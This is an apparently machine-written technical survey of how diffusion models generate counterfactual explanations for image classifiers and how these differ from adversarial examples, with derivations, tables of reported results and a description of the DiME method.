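# Diffusion-model counterfactual explanations of image classifiers and how they differ from adversarial examples

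## Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and diffusion models

A visual counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, is an edited copy of an image that stays close to the original, looks realistic, and receives a different label from an image classifier. Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable, use counterfactuals to find out which features a classifier relies on. Since 2022 many of their methods have used diffusion models, which are generative models that turn noise into realistic images. A difficulty throughout this work is that a tiny edit that a person can barely see may also change the classifier's decision. An image with such an edit is called an adversarial example, and almost the same optimisation finds adversarial examples and counterfactuals.

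A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier shows what would have to change in an image for the classifier to give it a different label. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with the example of a horse, which a person would say needs black and white stripes to be a zebra. Suppose a photograph labelled "horse" is edited so that the classifier labels it "zebra". If the edited photograph shows a striped animal in the same field, the classifier has probably linked zebras to stripes. If the animal stays brown and the grass turns into savanna, the classifier probably relies on the background. The classifier under study is called the explained classifier, and the class that the edit aims for (here "zebra") is the target class.

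The approach predates its use on images. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it for automated decisions about people. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant does not need to know how the model works internally, which in a modern network may involve millions of interacting variables.

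Augustin and colleagues require an image counterfactual to be valid, close to the original and realistic. To be valid, the edited image must be assigned to the target class with high probability by the classifier being explained. To be close, it must change as little as possible, for example altering the animal but not the field. To be realistic, it must look as much like a natural image as possible. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) list other desirable properties from the literature, including that several counterfactuals for one image should differ from each other and that users should be able to hold constant any features that cannot change.

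A counterfactual explanation depends on realism. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, point out that if an edit inserts an object unlike anything in the training data, nobody can tell whether the object itself or the strangeness of the image flipped the decision. Adversarial examples usually meet the first two requirements easily, but researchers disagree about whether realism is what separates them from counterfactuals.

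### Edited images and heatmaps

The more common way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the classifier's score. A heatmap marks locations, so it cannot separate two features that occupy the same place. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) applied three standard heatmap methods to two classifiers, one for pointy noses and one for big noses, and the maps for both highlighted the same area around the nose. The two classifiers have an inverse relationship, but this became visible only when the researchers edited the faces.

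Heatmaps can also fail to show that a classifier is using colour. Apples and oranges are both round, so a sensible classifier should tell them apart by colour. In *GANMEX* (2020), the usual heatmaps often highlighted the edges of the fruit, which falsely suggested that the classifier was using shape. Better heatmaps covered the whole fruit but still left the viewer to guess that colour was the reason, whereas an edited image shows the apple turning orange.

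Some features, such as the overall tone of a photograph, have no location. *Explaining in Style* (2021) lists size and colour among the attributes that heatmaps explain poorly, and *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) adds pattern and texture. Heatmaps may also steer people away from such features. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often, and colour and background less often, than those who did not.

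A single counterfactual may not show every feature that affects a classifier's decision. For a classifier of blond hair, *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) reports that either darkening the hair or adding a beard changes the decision to "non-blond". Someone who saw only the darker hair would not learn that a beard also affects the decision. Wachter and colleagues make the general point that a counterfactual which leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

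### The shared objective

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an image x′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

L(x′) = λ · ℓ(f(x′), y′) + d(x′, x)

Here x is the original image, f is the explained classifier and y′ is the target class. The classification loss ℓ falls as the classifier gives the target class a higher probability. The distance d measures how far the edited image is from the original, and λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the objective, and most methods use some variant of it.

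The search uses gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a neural network, but it keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image's pixels. Each step moves each pixel a little in the direction that lowers L. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the prediction comes close enough to the target.

The formula has terms for validity and closeness but none for realism, which causes problems even with only three variables. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. They then searched for the smallest change that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. With an ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another.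 Both answers lower the objective, but no real student could have these averages. Rescaling each variable by its usual spread brought the grade-point averages back into a normal range. Such simple rescaling won't make a counterfactual image realistic, because an image has tens of thousands of variables whose possible combinations depend on each other.

### Why the search finds faint noise

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that this effect grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. In a large image, changes too small to see can therefore alter the output substantially.

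The weights and probabilities in this example are invented but plausible. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. Suppose the average weight is 0.01 and each value moves by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to see. The score rises by about 4.9, enough to lift the probability of "smiling" from 10% to about 94%. To get the same effect from 1,000 values around the mouth, with weights of the same size, each would have to move by 0.49, or about half of the full range. The squared distance from the original image is about 49 times as large for this visible edit as for the invisible one. Gradient descent therefore spreads the change thinly over the whole picture.

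The L1 distance, which adds up absolute changes, removes that preference for spreading and favours edits to fewer pixels. However, these are the pixels with the largest weights, and they do not necessarily form a mouth.

A similar procedure works on deep networks, even though they are not linear. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, computes the gradient of the loss at the original image and changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss for the target class. Oueslati and colleagues warn that the search for a counterfactual can turn into this kind of attack.

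*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) offers an alternative to the explanation from high dimension. Using a toy image space with only two dimensions, it argues that adversarial examples arise wherever the boundary between two classes runs close to the data, whatever the number of pixels. On either account, the shortest route across the boundary may change almost nothing that a person would recognise. The target of the search can be pictured as a set defined in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which contains every pixel array that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. Minimising the objective leads to a nearby member of this set, which need not look like the class or like anything that could have been photographed.

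The search leaves the data manifold, which is the thin set of realistic images within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Almost every array of random pixel values looks like television static, so realistic images fill very little of that space. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) estimates the manifold's local shape by comparing an image with its nearest neighbours in a dataset. The neighbours vary a lot in directions that run along the manifold and barely differ in directions that lead off it. For example, faces in a dataset differ in pose and lighting but not by a faint fixed pattern of speckles, so adding such a pattern to a face takes the image off the manifold. Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they concluded that a counterfactual must come from a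 world that is possible as well as close.

Keeping the search near the manifold requires a model of what realistic images look like. Earlier methods used generative adversarial networks, which Oueslati and colleagues describe as often unstable to train, and variational autoencoders, which tend to produce blurry pictures. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) used diffusion models instead and were, as far as they knew, the first to do so.

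### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. During training, a program takes a clean image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε, drawn independently for every pixel value from a normal distribution:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The step number t sets the amount of noise. The coefficient ᾱₜ starts near 1, where the image is almost intact, and falls towards 0, where only noise remains. Each step s adds a small amount of noise with variance βₛ, and ᾱₜ is the product of the factors (1 − βₛ) up to step t. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule the image's weight √ᾱₜ is about 0.72 at step 250, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000. With the formula, the program can go straight to any noise level without computing the earlier steps.

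A neural network, the denoiser, receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted noise ε̂ and the true noise ε, over many images and randomly chosen steps. To do this, the network has to learn what images look like without noise. For example, it has to learn what faces look like to separate the noise from a face.

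To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

where z is the fresh noise and σₜ its strength. Up to a scale factor, the predicted noise points away from more probable noisy images, so subtracting it moves the picture towards what the model has learned to expect. That learned expectation, about which images and which combinations of features are likely, is the model's prior.

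Rearranging the noising formula, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives a guess at the clean image in a single step:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

This is the denoised estimate, x̂₀. Most classifiers have been trained only on clean images and are unreliable on noisy ones, so a method can pass x̂₀ to the classifier in place of xₜ. Under the training objective, the best prediction of the noise is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one (*An explicit formulation of the learned noise predictor*, 2025), so the denoised estimate is also an average of those images. They are nearly identical at low noise, which makes the estimate sharp, but at high noise they may show many different faces, which average to a blur.

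An explanation has to start from a particular photograph, and a picture generated from pure noise has no connection to it. The solution is to add only some noise to the photograph and denoise from there. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) developed this technique for image editing in *SDEdit*. They added a moderate amount of noise to crude paintings made of coloured strokes, then denoised them into realistic pictures with the same arrangement of shapes and colours.

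The layout survives because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and so largely averages out over a patch. At step 500 of the schedule above, a single pixel is mostly noise, with a weight of 0.28 on the image and 0.96 on the noise. Averaging over a 16-by-16-pixel patch shrinks the noise sixteenfold to 0.06, while a patch of blue sky still averages to blue. The denoiser can therefore recover where the sky is, but it has to generate new fine detail. Ho and colleagues observed this in faces, where a little noise removed only fine detail and a lot of noise left only large-scale features.

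Meng and colleagues found that adding more noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the input. On a scale from 0 (the input itself) to 1 (an unrelated random picture), values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. They also proved that, with high probability, the distance between input and output stays below a limit that grows with the noise level. Counterfactual methods weigh the same trade-off when choosing how much noise to start from. Jeanneret and colleagues started their 2022 method at step 60 of 200 for faces, while Augustin and colleagues started at step 100 of 200 for photographs of many kinds of object.

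Denoising alone produces a realistic variant of the original image but does not steer it toward the target class. Classifier guidance does so by shifting each denoising step along the classifier's gradient. The resulting change can still be only faint noise. When Augustin and colleagues guided the process with an ordinary classifier, the result hardly differed from the original, even though the classifier received the denoised estimate.

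Diffusion models need a lot of computation for large images. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced latent diffusion, which reduces this computation by first compressing each image into a much smaller array of numbers with a separately trained network. The diffusion model adds and removes noise in that array, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

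### Datasets and measures

The experiments often use two datasets, CelebA and ImageNet. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, of which researchers mostly use smiling and age. CelebA-HQ is a higher-resolution version. The standard version of ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes of objects and animals. A smile classifier has only two possible answers, so the target class is always the opposite of the prediction. On ImageNet, researchers have to choose the target class, and they usually pick one similar to the original, such as "gorilla" for a photograph of a chimpanzee.

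Most papers report some of the following measures:

- Flip rate is the share of edited images that the explained classifier assigns to the target class.
- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures realism by comparing two sets of images through the means and covariances of their features in a pretrained network; lower is better.
- Split FID (sFID) compares the edited images with originals from the other half of the dataset, so that no image is compared with its own source; lower is better.
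- LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is a distance between two images in the features of a neural network, tuned to human judgements of similarity; lower means more alike.
- SimSiam similarity (S³) is the cosine similarity between the original and the edited image as encoded by SimSiam, a network that learns without labels; higher means more alike.
- COUT (counterfactual transition) copies the edited pixels into the original, most-changed first, and tracks how quickly the classifier's probability moves from the old class to the target class; it runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that a few pixels carry most of the effect.

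Whether a low or high LPIPS value is better depends on which images are being compared. *DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of scanned documents, measures LPIPS between each edit and its original, where a low value shows that the edit stays close. Jeanneret and colleagues measure it between several counterfactuals for the same image, where a high value shows that the explanations are diverse.

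Jeanneret and colleagues noticed in 2023 that computing FID between counterfactuals and their originals makes almost any method look realistic, because most pixels are untouched. For split FID, they instead divide the dataset in two, edit one half, compare it with the other, and average over ten such divisions. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.98 for edits of smiles on CelebA-HQ and a split FID of 17.9 for the same method, although part of such a gap arises because FID tends to be higher on smaller sets of images.

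Their experiments also put numbers on the choice of noise level. FiRe adds noise to a photograph once and then adjusts the noisy image repeatedly at that fixed level, where a level of 0.4 means a mixture of 60% image and 40% noise. Zeng and colleagues varied only this level:

| Noise level | Flip rate | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.3% | 5.37 | 23.8 |
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 1.98 | 17.9 |
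| 0.6 | 99.9% | 8.14 | 27.2 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 12.6 | 35.1 |

With too little noise, the model could not always change the expression enough, and about one edit in eight failed. Above a noise level of 0.4, nearly every edit succeeded, but the images were less realistic. The lowest level did not give the most realistic images either, so choosing a noise level for this method does not simply trade realism for faithfulness.

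Improving one measure can also worsen another. When Zeng and colleagues let FiRe continue after the decision had flipped, COUT improved from 0.62 to 0.66 while FID worsened from 1.98 to 3.47. Adversarial examples also achieve a high flip rate with a small distance, so good scores on those two measures cannot show that an edit is meaningful.

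## What separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example

Researchers have proposed several ways to tell counterfactuals from adversarial examples, and they disagree about whether there is any formal difference. Wachter and colleagues raised the problem in 2017. They discussed DeepFool, a standard attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class, and called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". But they suspected that attacked images lie just off the data manifold, and they noted that attacks usually make small changes to many variables, whereas a useful explanation changes only a few. They concluded that counterfactuals could not yet explain image classifiers reliably.

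### How close the two searches come

For a linear classifier, some algebra shows how similar the two searches are. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared them for a score f(x) = w · x + b, where w is the list of weights and the decision changes when the score crosses zero. DeepFool changes the input by

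δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. With squared distance, the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed changes it by

δ = −f(x) · w / (‖w‖² + μ)

where μ is the weight on staying close to the original. Both changes point along w, so they alter the same features in the same proportions and differ only in length. Raising λ, the weight on the prediction, has the same effect as shrinking μ, and the two answers then converge.

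Deep networks are roughly linear near a given input. Using that approximation, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper bounds on the distance between a counterfactual and an adversarial example for the same input. The bounds tighten as the input's original score gets closer to the target score.

They also compared C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactuals, with the natural adversarial example attack. Both search with a generative model. If they use the same one and are allowed to change every feature, the two methods minimise the same quantity. Adding a generative model therefore does not by itself turn an attack into an explanation.

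Their experiments used records of income, bail decisions and credit applications. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each changed in the counterfactual and in the adversarial example, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. The table gives the range of average correlations for neural networks on the income and bail data.

| Methods compared | Rank correlation |
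|---|---|
| Both use plain gradients, or both use a generative model | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| One uses plain gradients, the other a generative model | 0.63 to 0.74 |

The way a method searched therefore affected the result more than whether its inventors meant it to explain or to attack. These datasets have few features, each with a clear meaning, so the figures may not carry over to images.

### Whether the change means anything

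Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and ask why counterfactuals explain a decision while adversarial examples only confuse people. They reject both of Wachter and colleagues' reservations about the equivalence. Changing few variables is not enough to make an example explanatory, because attacks that alter a single pixel can make a network misclassify an image, and the altered pixel explains nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since some still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs them with a cheap camera.

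On one view, a counterfactual explanation changes features that mean something to the person who receives it, such as income or age, whereas an adversarial example changes features that do not, such as the redness of one pixel. The explanation does not have to give a good reason for the decision. If changing an applicant's race would change a hiring decision, the counterfactual explains the decision and also gives grounds to reject it.

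Browne and Swift suggested looking for meaning inside the network. If researchers knew that a neuron responded to hubcaps, they could explain that the classifier would have labelled an image "car" instead of "building" if that neuron had been more active. But many neurons have no single meaning. One, for example, responded to cats, foxes and cars. Diffusion methods avoid this problem by producing a picture. They still change thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually, but together the changes may form a smile, which a viewer can recognise without knowing anything about the neurons.

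Changing a meaningful feature can still be an attack. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2021) imagines a bank whose model has learned that people with more pets tend to repay their loans. An applicant gets her loan approved by claiming to have two more pets than she really has. She has tricked the system by misreporting a feature that everyone understands.

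### An example in two dimensions

The smallest change that flips a classifier's label tends to be meaningless, but a model of realistic images can prevent this, as an invented example shows. Suppose each image is a point (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is how far the corners of a mouth turn up and x₂ is the strength of a faint speckle pattern that never occurs in real photographs. Real images all have x₂ = 0, so the data manifold is a straight line. The classifier labels an image "smiling" when x₁ + 10x₂ is positive.

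This classifier labels every real image correctly, because x₂ is always 0 in real images and only the sign of x₁ matters. Training did not reduce the large weight on x₂ because none of the training images contained speckles.

The image to be explained, (−2, 0), has a score of −2. The weights are (1, 10), so ‖w‖² is 101, and DeepFool's formula gives a change of 2 · (1, 10) / 101, or about (0.02, 0.20). The new image, about (−1.98, 0.20), is 0.2 away from the original and lies on the boundary between the classes. A slightly larger change in the same direction would change the classifier's output to "smiling". Nearly all of the change is speckle, and the mouth hardly moves.

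The nearest boundary point on the line of real images is (0, 0), which is 2 away, ten times as far. A search that minimises distance alone will never return it.

The program can keep the search on the line by projecting the gradient onto it, which keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the line. The gradient (1, 10) becomes (1, 0). This removes the speckle component, which made up 99% of the gradient's squared length. Each step now changes only the mouth, and the search reaches the boundary at (0, 0).

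There is no formula for the curved surface that real images lie on, but a generative model can be used instead. In the example, suppose a generator turns any number z into the image (z, 0). The program then searches over z instead of over pixels, so x₂ stays at 0. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case, in which searching over a generator's input changes the image in directions that run nearly along the data manifold. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) compares its own method of this kind to an adversarial attack on a compact representation of the image.

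The projection also hides the classifier's extreme sensitivity to speckles. Knowing about this sensitivity is useful to someone defending the classifier against attacks, but less useful to someone asking why it gave a real photograph its label, because speckles play no part in that decision.

### Likelihood under the data

*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a realistic image. Under its definitions, a counterfactual and an adversarial example must both lie within a distance δ of the original, and the classifier must prefer the target class for both. They differ only in the edited image's probability density under the true data distribution, which must be at least ε for a counterfactual and at most ε for an adversarial example. In the two-dimensional example, the speckled image has a density of zero and is adversarial, while an image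 just past (0, 0) on the line can be a counterfactual if δ is large enough.

Nobody knows the true density of real images, so Vaeth and colleagues estimated it with a diffusion model. They measured how many bits per pixel value a compression scheme based on the model would need to encode an image. Unlikely images need more bits, so an adversarial example should need many more than the original image.

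This was tested on two tasks. In SportBalls, an artificial dataset of balls on a white background, the edit had to remove every football. In CelebA, it had to add glasses to a face. The table shows the average number of extra bits per pixel value compared with the original, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | SportBalls | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | +0.3 (0.4) | −0.4 (0.2) |
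| Adversarial example | +0.4 (0.1) | +1.1 (0.4) |

The measure clearly separated counterfactual edits from adversarial ones on faces, but hardly did on SportBalls. A person could still tell the SportBalls edits apart at a glance, because the counterfactuals no longer showed a football and the adversarial changes were invisible.

For faces, part of the gap may reflect how the images were made, because Vaeth and colleagues used the same diffusion model to make the counterfactuals and to judge how likely they were. When they left out the classifier, so that the model regenerated the face without trying to add glasses, the result was −0.5. Regeneration alone therefore seems to make a face more likely under the model.

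A definition based on likelihood also excludes realistic adversarial examples. Freiesleben, however, holds that the dangerous adversarial examples are realistic images unlike those the classifier saw in training. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* likewise warns that the smallest change along the data manifold can still be adversarial.

### Misclassification

Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For instance, a counterfactual for a 3 might be a similar-looking 9, which the classifier correctly labels 9.

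Freiesleben also explains why the new label is so often wrong when the same search runs on images. Training images from different classes usually lie far apart, so an image that is very close to the original but gets a different label is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's predictions on such images are unreliable.

His definitions differ in a second, less important way. A counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, whereas an adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen distance. Suppose an explanation for a refused loan changes both the applicant's income and her gender, when changing her income alone would have been enough. She might wrongly conclude that her gender had affected the decision.

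In the two-dimensional example, the speckled image is the nearest one that changes the decision, so it is a counterfactual if Freiesleben's definition is taken literally. It is also adversarial, since a person would still say that the face is not smiling. The visible smile is ten times as far away and qualifies only under a different measure of distance or if the search is limited to real images. Freiesleben regards the choice of distance measure as an open problem.

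His definition of an adversarial example also requires the edited image's correct label, which may be expensive to obtain or may not exist. As a possible solution, he suggests defining adversarial examples as small changes to features that do not cause the true label.

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples in a more practical way. They generate counterfactuals while training a classifier and treat a search as finished when the target class reaches a chosen probability. They reuse images from unfinished searches as adversarial examples to make the classifier more robust. This distinction is convenient for training, but it depends on how far a search has progressed and does not show whether the change is meaningful.

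### When the classifier relies on a shortcut

The definitions conflict most clearly when the classifier is flawed. Bender and colleagues found such a case in 2023 in a system that counts follicles, the structures in which egg cells develop, in images of rat ovaries. A primordial follicle has one ring of granulosa cells around it, and a growing follicle has several. The system was accurate on test images, but heatmaps did not show that it used these rings or reveal what it used instead.

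The researchers then trained a classifier on masked images of single follicles and generated counterfactuals for it. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the edit made the follicle larger but added no granulosa cells. The classifier had learned to judge follicles by their size as a shortcut.

An expert would still call the enlarged follicle primordial because it has only one ring, but the classifier now wrongly labels it as growing. If the change is small enough, the image meets Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example. It also reveals a flaw that someone checking the classifier needs to see. An edit that added more rings might look more sensible, but it would hide that flaw.

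Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold can keep an edit realistic, but it does not show whether the edited feature defines the class. If x₁ in the two-dimensional example were the size of a follicle instead of the shape of a mouth, the calculation would be the same and the search would still end at (0, 0), but the edit would change a feature that should not affect the label.

Shortcuts of this kind are often called Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists several medical examples, including a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

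Bender and colleagues introduced the terms "true counterfactual" and "false counterfactual". A true counterfactual changes the feature that defines the class, such as the number of rings, while a false one changes the decision through some other feature, such as size. "False" refers to the task rather than the explanation, since a false counterfactual can accurately describe what the classifier does.

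*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a classifier of blond hair. Its training data contained few blond men, so it learned to associate blond hair with women. Some counterfactuals turned a blond woman into a blond man, and the classifier changed its answer to "non-blond" although the hair was still blond. These are false counterfactuals, and the researchers add them to the training data with their original label to correct the classifier.

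A counterfactual is true if a person or a second, more reliable classifier, called an oracle, also assigns the edited image to the target class. Otherwise, it is false.

The table applies each definition to three edits that make the classifier call a primordial follicle "growing", assuming all three are small enough.

| Definition based on | Faint noise | Extra rings of cells | Larger size, same ring |
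|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (Browne and Swift) | Adversarial | Counterfactual | Counterfactual |
| Likelihood (Vaeth and colleagues) | Adversarial | Counterfactual | Counterfactual, unless such follicles are too rare |
| Misclassification (Freiesleben) | Adversarial | Not adversarial | Adversarial |
| Defining feature (Bender and colleagues) | False counterfactual | True counterfactual | False counterfactual |

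Under Freiesleben's definition, the larger follicle can still be useful as an explanation, because an image can be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. He notes that misclassified counterfactuals are desirable when the aim is to find bugs or contest a decision. Discarding every misclassified edit as a failed explanation would remove the evidence of shortcuts. Tests that check whether other classifiers agree with the new label risk removing it too.

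A strict likelihood threshold might reject a realistic image because it is rare. A shortcut works because it usually occurs together with the real feature, so an edit that changes only the shortcut creates an unusual combination, such as a large follicle with a single ring.

The distinction between true and false counterfactuals has a different gap, which is that it does not separate noise from informative changes. An oracle would reject both the faint noise and the larger follicle, although a person can learn something only from the larger follicle. The method therefore relies on the program that generates the counterfactuals to avoid noise.

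*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* offers another criterion, which does not depend on the correct label. An edit is adversarial if it exploits a local quirk of the classifier rather than a broader pattern in how its output varies. By this standard, the larger follicle is a proper counterfactual if the classifier responds to size across many images. To find such patterns, the method trains a second network to imitate the classifier with smoother gradients, then uses those gradients to search. Freiesleben is wary of such substitute models because an explanation can mislead if the substitute does not match the original closely enough.

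## Steering a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient

Dhariwal and Nichol developed classifier guidance in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) to generate new images of a chosen class. Researchers then adapted it to produce counterfactuals.

### Deriving the guided step

The aim is to draw noisy images xₜ from p(xₜ | y′), the distribution of noisy images that belong to the target class y′. Bayes' rule rewrites this distribution as

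p(xₜ | y′) = p(xₜ) · p(y′ | xₜ) / p(y′)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The next step is to take the gradient with respect to the image, and p(y′) drops out because it does not depend on the image:

∇ log p(xₜ | y′) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y′ | xₜ)

The gradient of a log-probability with respect to the image is called a score, and it points towards more probable images. The diffusion model already provides the first term on the right, which is approximately −ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₜ), where ε̂ is the predicted noise. A classifier provides the second, so the diffusion model needs no labels or retraining. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) had already used a classifier in this way to generate small photographs of chosen classes.

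To apply the result, the program has to change the denoising step. Without guidance, it draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean μₜ and variance σₜ². The logarithm of that distribution is a downward parabola that peaks at μₜ. Over the short distance of one step, the classifier's log-probability is roughly a straight line with slope g. Adding a straight line to a parabola moves the peak by σₜ² · g and leaves the width unchanged, so the guided step is

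xₜ₋₁ = μₜ + s · σₜ² · g + σₜ · z

where z is fresh noise and s is the guidance scale, which is 1 in the derivation. For example, if a pixel's mean is 0.20, the variance is 0.01 and the slope is 5, guidance moves the mean to 0.25.

Dhariwal and Nichol found that a scale of 1 was too weak. Their classifier gave the images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. With a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images looked like the class. Multiplying the gradient by the scale s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier gives one image 90% and another 60%, a scale of 1 favours the first by a factor of 1.5, and a scale of 10 favours it by a factor of about 58. A larger scale therefore makes the images more typical of the class but less varied.

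Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, note that steering with a classifier's gradient resembles a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. They replace the gradient with the difference between two predictions of one diffusion model, made with and without the class label. This avoids the attack, but the guidance no longer uses the classifier that a counterfactual has to explain.

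### Why ordinary classifiers fail on noisy images

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images because the formula evaluates it on xₜ. Someone who wants to explain an existing classifier cannot do this, since retraining would produce a different classifier.

In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025), Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues measured how noise affects an ordinary classifier. They trained one network on clean CelebA faces and another on noised ones, both to recognise the label "female". The network trained on clean faces did no better than random guessing even before step 100 of the 400 noising steps. At step 100, their schedule still gives the image a weight of about 0.88, against 0.48 for the noise.

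Vaeth and colleagues also tracked how much the classifier's gradient changed between neighbouring steps, relative to the change in the image. The ordinary classifier's gradient changed far more than the noise-trained one's, so one step could push the image in a direction that the next step reversed. Rapidly changing gradients also undermine the derivation, which treats the classifier's log-probability as linear within each step. When they used the ordinary classifier's gradients directly to generate faces, the shifts were so large that the process produced no usable images.

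There are two ways to give the classifier a clean image instead of a noisy one. At each step, a program can run all the remaining denoising steps, which is slow but gives a sharp image, or use the diffusion model's denoised estimate, which is fast to compute but blurry at high noise.

### DiME

DiME, the method that Jeanneret and colleagues introduced in 2022, denoises fully at every step. It uses a diffusion model trained on faces without labels, and works as follows:

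1. The program adds noise to the photograph up to step 60 of 200.
2. It computes three losses. The classification loss falls as the explained classifier's raw score for the target class rises. The perceptual loss compares the current clean image with the original in the features of a pretrained network. The pixel loss adds up the absolute differences between the current noisy image and the original. At the first step, the original photograph serves as the clean image.
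3. It shifts the mean of the denoising step against the gradient of the combined loss and draws the next, slightly less noisy image.
4. From that image, it runs the diffusion model to the end without guidance. The result is the clean image for the next round of losses.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.
6. If the classifier's label has not flipped, it starts again with a larger weight on the classification loss. The weights are 8, 10 and 15, and an image that fails at 15 counts as a failure.

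The losses in step 2 depend on the clean image, but the program needs their gradient with respect to the noisy one. Calculating it exactly would require tracing the gradient back through every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead approximate it using the noising formula. With the noise held fixed, a change in the noisy image corresponds to a change 1/√ᾱₜ times as large in the clean one, so the program divides the gradient with respect to the clean image by √ᾱₜ.

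Full denoising takes a lot of computation. The 60 guided steps need 60 calls to the diffusion model, and the complete denoising runs between them need another 59 + 58 + … + 1 = 1,770. The total of 1,830 matches the figure of about 1,800 calls per explanation given by Jeanneret and colleagues.

To test whether using the clean image was worth this drawback, they took a small random sample of faces and varied the source of the classifier's gradient. The last column covers only the edits that flipped the label.

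| Source of the gradient | Flip rate | Average probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.6% | 74% |
| Noisy image | 19.7% | 70% |
| Original photograph at every step | 70.0% | 86% |
| Fully denoised image, guidance ends once the label flips | 97.3% | 65% |
| Fully denoised image throughout (DiME) | 97.9% | 92% |

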